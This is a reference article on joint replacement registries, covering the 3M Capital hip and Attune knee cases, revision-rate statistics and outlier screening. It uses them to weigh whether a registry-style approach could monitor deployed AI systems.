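# Joint replacement registries and the monitoring of deployed AI systems

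## What joint replacement registries are and why they were set up

A joint replacement registry is a database meant to record every artificial hip, knee or other joint that surgeons implant in a country or region, and to follow each one until a surgeon operates on it again or the patient dies. Sweden started the first national registries in the 1970s, and Australia and the United Kingdom now run very large ones. Surgeons and regulators value registries because they have shown, more than once, that a design already implanted in thousands of patients was failing faster than its rivals. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because someone has to find out how a system performs in wide use after it has passed its tests. It is not yet known whether the registry method would work for AI systems.

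### Implants, revisions and the limits of trials

In a total hip replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ball at the top of the thighbone and pushes a metal stem into the hollow of the bone. The stem carries a new ball, which turns in an artificial cup in the pelvis, often with a separate liner between them. Some stems are fixed with bone cement, while others have a surface that bone grows onto. In a knee replacement, a metal cap covers the end of the thighbone and a plate with a plastic bearing covers the top of the shinbone. The surgeon may also resurface the kneecap.

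These parts can work loose, wear out or dislocate, the joint can become infected, and the bone around the implant can break. An operation to treat one of these problems is called a revision. *Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Australian registry, defines a revision as the removal, replacement or addition of any component. A revision is major if it involves a primary component, such as the part in the thighbone, and minor if it involves only other components, such as the ball or the liner.

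Most artificial hips last, which makes it hard for a trial to identify a bad design. In the 1990s, registers in Sweden and in the Trent region of England both recorded about 0.7 revisions per 100 hips per year of use. At that rate, a trial that follows 100 patients for two years can expect one or two revisions. A hip with two and a half times that revision rate would produce three or four, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Some faults also appear only after years of use. The Royal College of Surgeons of England (2001), in *An Investigation of the Performance of the 3M™ Capital™ Hip System*, considered randomised trials ideal but "extremely problematic" for these reasons. A fifteen-year trial would probably report its results long after surgeons had adopted or abandoned the design.

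Many implants reach the market without a clinical trial of their own. Under Europe's older rules, a manufacturer could obtain the CE mark, the sign that a product meets European requirements, by showing that its design was equivalent to one already on sale. In *Improving the Safety of Legacy and New Implants in Today's Europe*, Tucker (2023) estimated that over 90% of implants got the mark this way. Tucker, a surgeon who chaired two British schemes for rating and monitoring implants, called the mark "a badge of hopeful expectation". If a hip implant has done well for thirty years, a close copy should do about as well, and requiring fifteen years of fresh evidence would delay every improvement by fifteen years. But equivalence depends on someone's judgement of which differences are small.

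### The first registries

John Charnley, the English surgeon whose cemented hip became the standard for others, asked for a central register in 1972. According to *Orthopaedic registries* (Porter, Armstrong and Howard, 2019), he wanted weekly returns from every surgeon and a yearly questionnaire to every patient, and expected colleagues to resist fiercely. Sweden acted first, with a knee register in 1975 and a hip register in 1979. Finland and Norway followed in the 1980s.

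The Australian Orthopaedic Association agreed in 1993 that Australia needed a joint replacement registry. Australian surgeons used implants and methods of fixation that the Scandinavian registers did not cover, so results from those registers could not simply replace local ones. The federal government approved funding in 1998, and collection began in September 1999, one state at a time. According to the registry's supplementary report (AOANJRR, 2023), the rollout finished by mid-2002, and 2003 was the first full year of national data. The registry logged its 2.5 millionth procedure, a hip replacement in Victoria, on 20 March 2026 (Australian Orthopaedic Association, *AOANJRR milestone*, 2026).

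England had two regional registers by the early 1990s. Clinicians recommended a national one in 1996, but it was not set up until a single product changed minds.

### The 3M Capital hip

3M Health Care designed the Capital hip in 1990 and began selling it in Britain in 1991. It modelled the hip on Charnley's and regarded the differences as small. No specific regulation governed new hip implants at the time. The health department confirmed that the Capital had gone on sale without clinical trials, according to The Independent's 1998 report *Faulty artificial hip was never tested*. The hip was cheap, at £250 to £350. By 1997 the company had supplied 4,688 Capital hips to 79 centres, according to the Royal College; Porter and colleagues give 4,669 hips and 95 centres.

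The Capital was really four products. The stem came either in one piece with its ball ("monobloc") or with a separate ball ("modular"), and each of these came with either a rounded back or a flange near the top. The modular stems were titanium alloy, which is about half as stiff as the stainless steel of Charnley's stem and wears more easily. 3M roughened all its stems with the same shot-blasting process, which left the softer titanium about twice as rough as the Charnley's surface. The flange was also a different shape from the Charnley's. The rasp supplied with the hip left room for only a millimetre of cement around the stem, but the orthopaedic surgeons who later advised the investigation wanted at least two.

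These changes might combine, with a flexible stem bending a little at each step, its rough surface grinding against the cement, and the debris helping to destroy the bone that holds the implant in place. The investigators for the Royal College of Surgeons of England thought that some combination of factors was the likely cause but could not say which. Five years after a first operation, 97.1% of the monobloc round-back stems were still in place, about what is expected of a good hip, compared with 89.2% of the modular flanged ones. Hospitals tended to favour one variant or another, so the figures cannot fully separate the effect of the design from that of the surgeons who chose it. The investigators still judged design the most plausible explanation, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a small change in design".

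Surgeons first raised doubts publicly at a conference in 1995, where they reported more revisions than they had expected. 3M surveyed its customers, found that surgeons had revised about 5% of the hips by January 1996, and considered that normal for the industry. The Medical Devices Agency, then the British regulator, opened an investigation in the summer of 1996. On 19 February 1998, it issued a Hazard Notice that advised recalling every patient. 3M had stopped selling the hip eleven months earlier, for commercial reasons.

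The deputy chief medical officer, Jeremy Metters, explained the delay to The Independent by saying that officials had followed up the early reports but failed to get the evidence they needed. Firm figures had arrived from three hospitals only the week before the notice, and they showed that one hip in five had failed within five years. The later national investigation put the five-year failure rate for all Capital hips, before the notice, at about 9%. That is still poor, but it is less than half the rate at the three hospitals, and nobody could have calculated it without also counting the hips that had caused no trouble.

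The investigators also asked when a national registry would have exposed the problem. They took the Swedish and Trent rate of 0.7 revisions per 100 hip-years as the standard and compared the Capital's record with it year by year. The modular flanged variant would have stood out by the end of 1993, when 451 had been implanted and 11 revised. The Capital range as a whole would have stood out by the end of 1994, or during 1995 against a more lenient standard. Surgeons implanted more than 700 more modular flanged stems after 1993. These dates rely on hindsight, because nobody had worked out the standards in 1993 and the earliest date assumes that an analyst would have thought to separate the variants. For the range as a whole, a registry would have raised the alarm only a little sooner than the surgeons at the conference did, but it would have provided stronger evidence. In 1995 the regulator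 had enough evidence to be suspicious but not enough to act, and that remained so for more than two years.

Then hospitals had to find the patients. 3M knew how many hips it had sold to each hospital but could not tell which patients had received them. The Independent reported one estimate that cross-checking the medical records would take two to three weeks; Metters expected several months. Two years later the investigation had located 3,947 implants, and by April 2001 the total had reached 4,403. The research team knew of no hospital with a searchable list of its implants, so staff searched paper records by hand. Each hip came with labels that gave its batch and catalogue numbers, but for more than a quarter of the hips those numbers were missing from both the patient's notes and the operating theatre's records. Some notes described a Charnley although the labels beside them were for a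 Capital, and some hospitals had closed or merged.

The recall also affected the revision rate, which jumped from 1.8 to 8.3 per 100 hip-years in the year after the notice and dropped to 1.0 the following year. The jump reflected the response to the recall, not a sudden deterioration in the hips. Doctors were examining people they would not otherwise have seen, 3M had promised to pay for revisions, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate. Because a revision depends on a decision to operate as well as on the implant failing, news about a product can change its revision rate.

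The government set up the National Joint Registry for England and Wales in 2002, and it started collecting data in April 2003. That September a member of parliament asked how many patients had needed a revision within three, five and ten years. The minister replied that the department could not say (Hansard, 2003). Its hospital statistics did not identify individual patients, so it could not tell which operations belonged to the same person.

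### One record, from operation to revision

Suppose a woman of seventy has her left hip replaced in Adelaide. At the time of surgery, hospital staff fill in a form covering the patient, the operation (date, side, diagnosis, how the surgeon fixed the implant) and the components, down to the catalogue number. The hospital posts its forms to the registry once a month. Zhou and colleagues note that no Australian hospital had moved to electronic submission by 2025. Registry staff type in the details and query anything that looks wrong.

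If the hip does well, she never hears from the surgeon about it again, and no further operation is added to her record. Twice a year the registry compares its files with the national death index, so that it stops counting her hip as "still working" once she has died. If a surgeon in Brisbane revises the hip nine years later, that hospital also sends in a form. A monthly matching program looks for operations on the same joint and side of the same patient, and links the revision to the original implant. The side matters because a patient may have implants in both hips. In the Capital investigation, staff sometimes gave both of a person's hips the same identifier, and the researchers then struggled to join their two databases.

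This way of joining records is called linkage, and in England and Wales it depends on the patient's NHS number. If a hospital leaves the number out, a national tracing service looks it up from the patient's name, date of birth and postcode. The National Joint Registry's *Data Completeness and quality* reports that 94.27% of all records since 2003 carry a usable identifier. Patients there can refuse to have their personal details stored. The registry then keeps the details of the operation and implant without identifying the patient, so it cannot link a later revision to them. Australia's registry does not ask for consent but lets patients opt out by telephone.

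A registry's own records cannot show which operations are missing, so registries check them against other sources. The Australian registry compares its records with those of the state and territory health departments, and captures about 99% of hip, knee and shoulder replacements. The British registry runs an automated audit that compares each hospital's own system with what the hospital submitted, so that staff can add missing operations. The latest audit found coverage of 97.66% for the year to March 2023. Porter and colleagues report that British coverage was just over 43% in 2004, 80% in 2006 and about 95% in 2015. They attribute the slow start to the fact that public hospitals were not required to take part until 2011 (the National Joint Registry's *About the NJR* gives both 2010 and 2011). Most of the rise came before then, so the requirement cannot fully explain it.

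By November 2025 the registry held records of more than 4.5 million procedures, according to the *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025* from HQIP, the health-quality body that hosts the registry. Few other registries are as complete, or as open about their completeness. A systematic review, *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries*, found that only 16 of 26 European orthopaedic registries published the share of patients or procedures they captured. Ireland's register does not yet cover every hospital that performs joint replacements.

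### From implants to AI systems

A deployed AI system is one that people outside its development team use for real purposes. Examples include a chat assistant, a tool that drafts letters for a clinic, and a program that sorts job applications. At any moment, people are using a particular version of the system, meaning the model together with the instructions, tools and settings it runs with. Monitoring after release means collecting evidence about how the system performs in that use, and device regulators call the equivalent post-market surveillance. The evidence includes usage logs, repeated tests, complaints and incident reports. Each incident report describes a single harmful or faulty event, so it can't be used to work out how often such events happen. Performance can change even when the version does not, because the users or the setting have changed. This is usually called drift.

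The case for borrowing from joint registries can be put as an argument in premises. The reconstruction is this reference's own.

1. Joint registries have found failing designs that were already in wide use.
2. They could do so because six conditions held:
   - a stable product identity, so that a catalogue number means the same object in every hospital;
   - a full count of exposure, which includes the implants that gave no trouble;
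   - a common outcome, revision, that every hospital reports in the same way;
   - a comparison class of similar implants;
   - follow-up of each implant over years;
   - someone able to act on the result, such as a surgeon, a manufacturer or a regulator.
3. AI deployments meet these conditions already, or people could arrange for them to do so.
4. Therefore a registry of AI deployments could find failing systems in wide use.

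The first premise is well documented. The Australian registry flagged the ASR hip, a metal-on-metal design, in 2007, three years before its worldwide withdrawal. The Capital hip mainly concerns the second premise, because it shows the effects of lacking most of the six conditions, as Britain did. The investigation had to take its comparison group from Trent and Sweden. But surgeons noticed the Capital's failures without a registry, so the conditions are necessary only to find a bad product early and prove the case, not to find it at all. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee speed either, since Tucker lists the metal-on-metal hips under the heading "where we did not do well".

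Most of the dispute will be over the third premise, especially the words "could arrange", which cover anything from adding a field to a log file to passing an act of parliament. Identifying the product, for example, is harder with AI systems than with implants. A stem cemented into a thighbone in 1992 was still the same object in 1998, yet hospitals mixed it up with another. A chat assistant can go through several versions in a few months under a single name, and its users may never know.

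## Counting revisions against everyone who received the implant

Of the six conditions, a full count of exposure is the one that lets a registry turn reports of failure into a failure rate. This count is the rate's denominator, and it covers every implant of a design that surgeons put into a defined group of patients over a defined period. Each implant adds the time from the day of surgery until a surgeon revises it, the patient dies or the analysis period ends. One implant in use for one year adds one component year.

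The revisions and the exposure must come from the same implants. Dividing the revisions at three hospitals by a manufacturer's worldwide sales gives a meaninglessly small number, because the revisions at all the other hospitals are missing.

### Counts, proportions and rates

Suppose that surgeons have used a popular knee design for years and a new one for a short time, with these results:

| | Popular design | New design |
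|---|---|---|
| Implants | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Average follow-up | 4 years | 3 years |
| Component years | 200,000 | 3,000 |
| Revisions | 1,000 | 45 |
| Proportion revised | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Revisions per 100 component years | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The popular design looks 22 times worse than the new one if we count revisions. But the new design seems to fail a little over twice as often if we compare the proportion of implants revised. It fails three times as often if we compare rates, which account for its implants having had a year less in which to fail. A collection of incident reports, whether about knees or AI systems, provides only the count.

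Differences in follow-up can mislead just as badly with real implants. *Is there an increased revision rate due to early tibial component loosening* (van Duren, France and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,202 cemented knee replacements at a centre in Nottingham. The Attune and its predecessor, the PFC Sigma, had almost the same revision rates, at 0.30 and 0.32 revisions per 100 component years. But surgeons had revised 1.6% of the Attunes and 2.9% of the Sigmas, because the average Attune had been in place for 5.3 years and the average Sigma for 9.1.

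The rate has its own weakness because it treats every year after surgery as equally risky. A hundred knees followed for their first year and ten knees followed for their first ten years both count as 100 component years, but knees fail more often early on. *Lay Summary* (Lewis, Gill and colleagues, 2025), the Australian registry's guide for patients, reproduces figures for 482,373 total knee replacements. Surgeons had revised an estimated 2.7% within three years and 5.3% within ten, or about 0.9 percentage points a year at first and less than 0.4 a year after that. A new design has all its knees in the risky early years, so its rate can look worse than that of an equally good older design. In the made-up example, where the averages are three and four years, this would explain only a small part of the threefold gap. It matters more for designs further apart in age, and comparing implants at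 the same time after surgery corrects for it.

### Cumulative percent revision

The cumulative percent revision is the estimated share of implants revised by a given time after surgery. If every patient had been observed for ten years, the ten-year figure would be the number of implants revised divided by the number implanted. But patients receive the implant at different times, so when the data are analysed, some had their operation ten years ago and others last month. Registries account for this with the Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958.

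In a simple example, a registry tracks ten hip implants. Surgeons revise three of them, after one, three and five years. Four others were implanted more recently, so the registry has followed two of them for only two years and two for only four. The last three are still working after more than five years.

| Years since surgery | What happens | Hips under observation just before | Share that get through this step | Share still in place | Cumulative percent revision |
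|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One revision | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Follow-up ends for two recent patients | 9 | all | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | One revision | 7 | 6/7 | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| 4 | Follow-up ends for two more | 6 | all | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| 5 | One revision | 4 | 3/4 | 57.9% | 42.1% |

At each revision, the analyst calculates the share of hips under observation that were not revised, then multiplies it by the shares from earlier revisions. By year three, the product is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77.1%. In general, if *d* hips are revised when *n* are under observation, the share not revised at that moment is 1 − *d*/*n*, and the product of these shares so far is the share of hips still in place. Subtracting that product from 100% gives the cumulative percent revision, which AOANJRR's *Assessing Prosthesis Performance* defines the same way.

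The Kaplan-Meier method counts each patient for as long as the registry has information about them, which makes it better than two simpler calculations. Dividing the three revisions by all ten hips gives 30%, but that treats the four recent patients as if their hips had already lasted five years. Leaving those patients out gives three out of six, or 50%, but ignores the years for which their hips did work. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that hips with short follow-up will fail at the same rate as the others. That is usually reasonable when follow-up is short only because the operation was recent, but less so if the product or the way surgeons fit it has changed in the meantime.

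In the final step of the table, one hip moves the estimate by 19 percentage points. To avoid showing such jumps, the Australian registry ends each curve when the number of implants under observation falls to 10% of the starting number or to 100, whichever is smaller. Estimates based on large numbers of implants are very precise. For the 482,373 knees, the 95% confidence interval around the ten-year figure of 5.3% is 5.2% to 5.4%.

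### Patients who die first

Many people who receive a new hip die with it still working. The Kaplan-Meier method treats them like the recent patients in the table, whose follow-up has ended and whose hips might still fail later. But patients who have died can't have a revision, so statisticians call death a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event they are trying to count.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) shows the effect with five patients. One dies after three years, one has a revision after five, one dies after seven, and two are alive with the original hip at ten. Four patients are under observation when the revision happens, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate is one in four, or 25%. The cumulative incidence instead keeps the patient who died after three years in the denominator, counted as no longer needing a revision. This gives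 one in five, or 20%, which is the share of patients who had a revision.

The gap between the Kaplan-Meier estimate and the cumulative incidence depends on how many patients die. In the Danish hip register, Ranstam and colleagues found a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 4.3% and a cumulative incidence of 4.1% at five years, and 8.5% and 7.2% at ten. *Competing risks survival analysis applied to data from the Australian Orthopaedic Association* (Gillam, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) reports a much wider gap among frail patients aged 75 to 84 who had received a one-piece partial hip after a hip fracture. For these patients, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at five years was 6.3% and the cumulative incidence was 4.3%. For people under 70 with arthritis, the two methods differed by about one part in seventy.

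Gillam and colleagues regard the higher figure as an overestimate and advise reading published registry results cautiously. Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Are competing risks models appropriate to describe implant failure?*, reply that the two methods measure different things. Kaplan-Meier estimates how often the implant would fail if no patient died first. The cumulative incidence estimates how many revisions surgeons will perform, which also depends on how long patients live. Sayers and colleagues simulated 1,000 implants that all failed within ten years, first in patients who never died and then in patients who did. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was the same both times, but the cumulative incidence was lower in the simulation with deaths.

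Sayers and colleagues have the better argument for finding bad designs, as the Australian data on broken hips illustrate. Gillam and colleagues also studied a partial hip with a separate head. At five years, its Kaplan-Meier estimate of revision was 5.6%, against 6.3% for the one-piece hip, and the difference over the whole study was statistically significant. The five-year cumulative incidence was 4.3% for both hips. Patients with the one-piece hip were more likely to die, which hid its higher failure rate. A hospital planning its operating lists would want the 4.3%, but that figure would mislead a surgeon choosing between the two hips.

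The Kaplan-Meier estimate still depends on the assumption that the patients who died would have had revisions at the same rate as the survivors. Gillam and colleagues doubt this. Sayers and colleagues defend it by pointing out that failing metal-on-metal hips did not lead to a short-term rise in diseases such as cancer. That is evidence that bad implants do not kill many patients, but it doesn't show whether surgeons avoid operating on very ill patients, a possibility that Ranstam and colleagues raise. If they do, some failed implants are never revised, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate understates how often implants fail in frail patients. This error should largely cancel out in a comparison of two designs used in similar patients.

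### Hazard ratios and patient mix

Registries often compare two designs using a hazard ratio, which is the revision rate of one design divided by that of the other at the same time after surgery, among implants still in place. A ratio of 2 means the first design is being revised at twice the rate of the second, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are the same.

The ratio can change over the years. The Australian registry compared hips with liners of an older plastic to hips with liners of cross-linked plastic. In the first three months the ratio was 0.84, slightly in favour of the older plastic, but after nine years it was 3.10 against it. A single average can hide such a reversal. Ranstam and colleagues give an example of two implants with an overall ratio of 1.08, close enough to 1 to suggest no difference. The ratio was 0.77 in the first five years and 1.67 after ten years, so an early comparison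 would have favoured the implant that did worse in the end.

Revision rates can also differ between designs because of who receives them. In Nottingham, patients aged 75 or over had a revision at 0.4 times the rate of those under 65. Suppose two equally good designs both have 1.0 revisions per 100 component years in younger patients and 0.4 in older ones. If surgeons give the first design to four younger patients for every older one, its overall rate is 0.88. If they give the second to four older patients for every younger one, its rate is 0.52. The first design looks about 70% worse only because its patients are younger.

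Adjustment removes this kind of difference. In effect, the analyst compares the designs among women in their sixties, then among men in their sixties and so on, and combines the results. In the example, the adjusted hazard ratio would be 1. Registries normally adjust for age and sex with a statistical model, which can include other characteristics too.

Registries can adjust only for what they record. *The role of national registries in improving patient safety*, a 2017 debate paper, notes that most registries have little information about patients' smoking, obesity or other illnesses. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Australian registry added a score for general health in 2012 and body mass index in 2015, so neither is available for its earlier patients. If surgeons choose one design for heavier patients and the registry has not recorded their weight, some of the effect of weight will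 look like an effect of the design.

### The Attune knee

DePuy Synthes launched the Attune in 2011 to succeed the PFC Sigma, which had a good long-term record. Six years later Bonutti, Khlopas and colleagues (2017), in *Unusually High Rate of Early Failure of Tibial Component in ATTUNE*, described 15 Attune knees that had needed a revision, on average 19 months after the first operation. In all 15, the metal plate on the shinbone had come away clean from its cement, which stayed on the bone. Most loosening happens between the cement and the bone. X-rays had shown signs of loosening in only two of the 15. Bonutti and colleagues listed smaller pockets for the cement and a smoother underside than the Sigma's among the possible causes. They also searched MAUDE, the American database of incident reports about medical devices, and found 204 reports on the Attune from January and February 2017,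 21 of which described the same failure.

Despite its title, the article contains no rate. All 15 knees had been implanted at other hospitals, so the total number of Attunes they came from was unknown. *Isolated Group of Failures without Denominator* (2017), a letter to the journal, made this objection within weeks. It suggested that the cases might come from more than 100,000 operations, which would make the failure very rare, and called for a registry study. The objection was sound, but dividing the 15 cases by 100,000 would understate the failure rate, because three hospitals would have seen only a fraction of the failures among so many knees. The incident reports could not establish the rate either. Bonutti and colleagues thought that many failures went unreported, partly because a rival company whose implant replaces an Attune cannot supply data on the one removed.

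The case series showed how these knees failed and that the failure might not appear on an X-ray, which was useful to a surgeon with a patient in unexplained pain. A registry form with a box for "loosening" would not have shown on which side of the cement the plate had come loose.

Registry figures on frequency were available that same summer. At a European congress, DePuy Synthes presented an analysis of 10,605 Attune knees in the British registry. ORTHOWORLD's *New ATTUNE Knee Implant Survivorship Data from DePuy Synthes* reported a cumulative revision rate of 1.3% at four years, compared with 1.9% for all total knee replacements. The company had an obvious interest in publicising this, but the data and the comparison group came from the registry. The figures made widespread early failure in Britain unlikely. They were weaker evidence about loosening in particular, since a fall in another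 cause of revision can offset a rise in loosening. The knee had also been launched recently, so the four-year figure probably rested on a small share of the 10,605.

Longer follow-up has been reassuring. *Comparison of Midterm Results between the ATTUNE and PFC Sigma* (2025) covers 24,863 Attune and 13,544 Sigma knees in the Australian registry. At eight years the cumulative percent revision was 3.3% for the Attune and 3.2% for the Sigma. Loosening accounted for 20.5% of Attune revisions and 21.5% of Sigma revisions. Because the overall revision percentages are nearly equal, revisions for loosening must be about equally common too. The loosening shares alone would not show this, because their denominator is revisions rather than implants, and a design with twice as many revisions of every kind would have the same share. The confidence interval for the Attune's cumulative percent revision,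 2.6% to 4.1%, still leaves room for a modest difference in either direction.

Revision rates for the same brand vary widely between countries. *Comparison of revision rates and epidemiological data*, a review of five registries, gives five-year rates for the Attune knee from 1.7% in the United States to 6.3% in Switzerland. Registries differ in how completely they capture revisions, and countries may differ in their patients and in how readily surgeons operate again. A country's rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether the Attune is a good knee, and has to be compared with the rates for other knees in the same registry.

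One study with a proper denominator did find a serious problem. Van Duren and colleagues list seven earlier studies that compared the Attune with other knees, and only one, by Lachiewicz and colleagues in 2021, found significantly more revisions for loosening. In that study, surgeons had revised 17 of 166 Attunes for loosening, but only 2 of 511 other knees. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. All the Attunes were one variant, with a fixed bearing and a shape that does the job of a ligament at the back of the knee. The variant, the way surgeons cemented it or the patients might be responsible. A national average over all Attunes could stay normal while one group of patients did badly, so the registry results and this study can both be right.

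DePuy Synthes released a redesigned shinbone plate, the Attune S+, in 2017, with undercut cement pockets and a rougher surface. In *Response to: Confidence in the ATTUNE Knee* (2017), which answered the company's criticism of the original article, Bonutti and colleagues took the redesign as apparent confirmation of the faults they had identified. The redesign fits their explanation, but a company might also change a part to reassure its customers, and the change doesn't show how often the old plate failed.

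It is hard to tell from small studies whether the new plate is better. *Low Rates of Early Aseptic Loosening of the Cemented Attune S+* reports no loosening among 47 patients after an average of 21.6 months. With so few patients, a true rate of up to about 6% could have produced no cases. In Nottingham, surgeons had revised one of 557 S+ knees for a loose shinbone plate, and six of 1,849 knees with the original plate. Allowing for the shorter follow-up of the S+, the two rates were about the same, but one more or one fewer S+ failure would have changed that.

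## How a registry decides that a design is failing

Registries follow hundreds of designs and have to decide which ones to investigate, often from counts as small as those for the Attune S+. A registry has to avoid condemning sound implants after one or two unlucky operations, without waiting for certainty while surgeons go on using bad ones. Since 2004 the Australian registry has handled this in three stages. A computer screens every implant, registry staff investigate the ones it selects, and a panel of surgeons reviews the results before the registry names any implant in its annual report.

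### The automatic screen

AOANJRR publishes the criteria for the first stage. The computer selects an implant, or a combination such as one stem with one cup, if it meets both of these conditions:

- its revision rate per 100 component years is more than twice that of its class;
- the probability of that many revisions, if the implant really failed at the class rate, is below 0.05.

It must also meet one of these two:

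- surgeons have implanted it at least ten times;
- surgeons have revised at least 75% of the implants, and at least two of them.

The last condition lets the registry identify a badly failing implant early. If surgeons have used an implant only four times and have already revised three, the registry does not have to wait for a tenth patient.

The probability comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of independent events when the average number is known. If *m* revisions are expected, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The probability of a result at least that bad is the sum of the chances for *k* and every higher number.

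Suppose the class rate is 0.7 revisions per 100 component years and a new hip has built up 400 component years, so the expected number of revisions is 2.8. If surgeons have done seven revisions, the hip's rate is 1.75, or two and a half times the class rate, and the probability of seven or more at the class rate is about 0.024. The computer selects the hip. With six revisions, the hip's rate would still be more than double the class rate, but the probability would be 0.065 and the computer would not select it.

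A hip with only 100 component years and two revisions would have a rate of 2.0, which is nearly three times the class rate and looks worse than the first hip's. But with 0.7 revisions expected, two or more would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so the computer would not select it. The probability of three or more is 0.034, so a third revision would trigger selection.

For widely used implants, the doubling rule matters more than the probability. A hip with 10,000 component years is expected to have 70 revisions. If it has 100, the probability of so many occurring by chance is less than one in a thousand, but the screen does not flag the hip because its rate is only 1.4 times that of the class. Its patients have had 30 more operations than expected, compared with about four more for the hip that the computer selected. The screen is therefore better at finding very bad implants than moderately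 bad ones in wide use.

Published descriptions differ on whether the registry's threshold is twice the class median or twice the class rate. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "twice the class median". AOANJRR's own criteria refer to the rate of the group, as does *Identification of implant outliers in joint replacement registries*, a 2023 review by de Steiger, Hallstrom and colleagues whose first author works with the registry. The current rule almost certainly uses the class rate, because the Poisson calculation requires it to work out the expected number of revisions. The registry also excludes from the class rate any component that makes up more than 25% of the class, a precaution that would hardly matter with a median.

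The precaution matters a great deal when the comparison is with an average, because a bad implant that is widely used raises the average it is judged against. An implant with a quarter of the class's exposure would have to fail at more than three times the rate of the others to exceed twice the combined rate, and one with half the exposure could never exceed it.

### Review by staff and surgeons

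In the second stage, the registry's directors and statisticians look for confounding, a difference in the patients, the surgeons or the other components that could explain the result. They calculate a hazard ratio adjusted for age and sex, and the implant goes forward if it differs significantly from the rest of its class, even if the ratio is below two.

For example, *Hip, Knee and Shoulder Arthroplasty* (Smith, Gill and colleagues, 2023), the registry's annual report for 2023, named the CPT stem used with the G7 cup. Surgeons in 140 hospitals had implanted this pair 3,172 times since 2016 and had revised 85, or 1.45 per 100 component years. The hazard ratio was only 1.37. Average follow-up was under two years, so early revisions probably inflated the crude rate.

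Surgeons had also used the pair unusually often in patients without osteoarthritis, whose operations can be more difficult. Staff therefore repeated the analysis on the 1,950 patients with osteoarthritis, and the revision rate was still higher than that of other hips. They ran it again with and without one range of G7 cups that the registry had named the year before, and the rate was higher both times.

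In another case, the CPCS stem with the Reflection cup had a cumulative percent revision of 23.6% at 18 years, but the extra analysis showed that the excess came only from cups made of an older plastic. With cross-linked plastic, the same combination did no worse than other hips. The registry named only the older version, which surgeons had not used since 2011.

Most of the implants the computer selects never appear in the report. AOANJRR says this is mainly because there were too few operations or because it could not rule out confounding.

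The third stage is a workshop with surgeons from the Australian Orthopaedic Association's Arthroplasty Society. It is open to any member, with places going to those who apply first. Participants can ask for further analyses, and regulators sometimes attend. In August 2023, 24 hip specialists and 21 knee specialists took part. That year's report named four conventional total hips, three total knees and two shoulders for the first time. The report lists named implants in three groups: newly identified, re-identified and still used, and identified but no longer used.

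### Different rules in different countries

Few registries name failing implants publicly. De Steiger and colleagues found 36 registries with websites, and only five of them did so. Only eight of the 26 European orthopaedic registries in *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries* publish the details of a procedure for finding outliers. The rules also differ among the registries that have them:

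| Registry | Comparison | Threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Other implants in the class | More than twice the class rate, with a Poisson probability below 0.05 | Staff investigate, then surgeons review |
| England and Wales | The implant's group | Level 1: twice the group rate; level 2: 1.5 times | Level 1: report to the regulator and notice to the manufacturer; level 2: warning letter to the manufacturer |
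| New Zealand | Hip combinations with at least 50 operations, ranked by revision rate | No fixed multiple | The registry identifies those with higher rates in its report |
| Switzerland | Combinations with similar features, in similar patients | More than twice the reference rate | Separate analysis, after which an advisory board may confirm the outlier |

In England and Wales, the registry weights the group rate by the relevant types of implant, according to *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models*. It also takes confidence intervals into account at level 1, which could make a large difference. Seven revisions in 400 component years give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.6 per 100. If the whole interval had to lie above twice the group rate, the registry would not flag the hip that the Australian screen selects.

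Suppose a widely used hip has 1.3 revisions per 100 component years in every country. If the class rate in England and Australia is 0.7, the hip's rate is 1.86 times the class rate, which is high enough for a warning letter in England but too low for the Australian screen to flag it. If hips in Switzerland generally did better, with a class rate of 0.6, the same hip's rate would be 2.17 times the class rate, and it would be a potential outlier there.

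Such disagreement is common. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* (Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 brands of total knee still in use that the Australian, British, Swedish or Swiss registry had named as outliers. About two-thirds of the brands were named by only one registry, and just one, the Journey, was named by all four. Only the Australian registry named the Score, which surgeons there had implanted 4,686 times. It also named the Attune on the basis of 854 implants, but it holds data on more than 24,000, so the listing must concern only part of the brand.

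Sometimes other countries have no data on an implant. The Vanguard XP knee failed early at a high rate in Michigan. *Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan* explains that surgeons used it mainly in certain areas and that it did not appear in other registries' reports. An implant's absence from a country's list of poorly performing implants is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Bad results in several countries' registries are more informative, because they cannot all be due to the same local surgeons and patients.

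### Choosing the standard

The class rate depends on which implants are in the class. Australia leaves out metal-on-metal hips with heads larger than 32 mm, because so many of them failed. The ASR cup is an extreme example, with 2,063 revisions among 4,421 conventional hips. Suppose such hips made up a tenth of the exposure and failed at 4.0 per 100 component years, while the rest failed at 0.7. The class rate would rise to 1.03 and the threshold from 1.4 to 2.06, so the hip with a rate of 1.75 would no longer exceed it.

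*What is the most appropriate comparator group to use* (2023) took this further, using 413,417 Australian hip replacements for osteoarthritis. The analysis removed the large metal-on-metal hips from the comparator group, then other outdated bearing surfaces, then stems with exchangeable necks and designs for special purposes, and finally every remaining implant the registry had already named. The group's cumulative percent revision at ten years fell to 4.30%, from 4.93% with only the large metal-on-metal hips removed. Against this stricter standard, the screen flagged 13 more components. Any lower threshold would flag more, so the number alone does not show that those 13 were bad.

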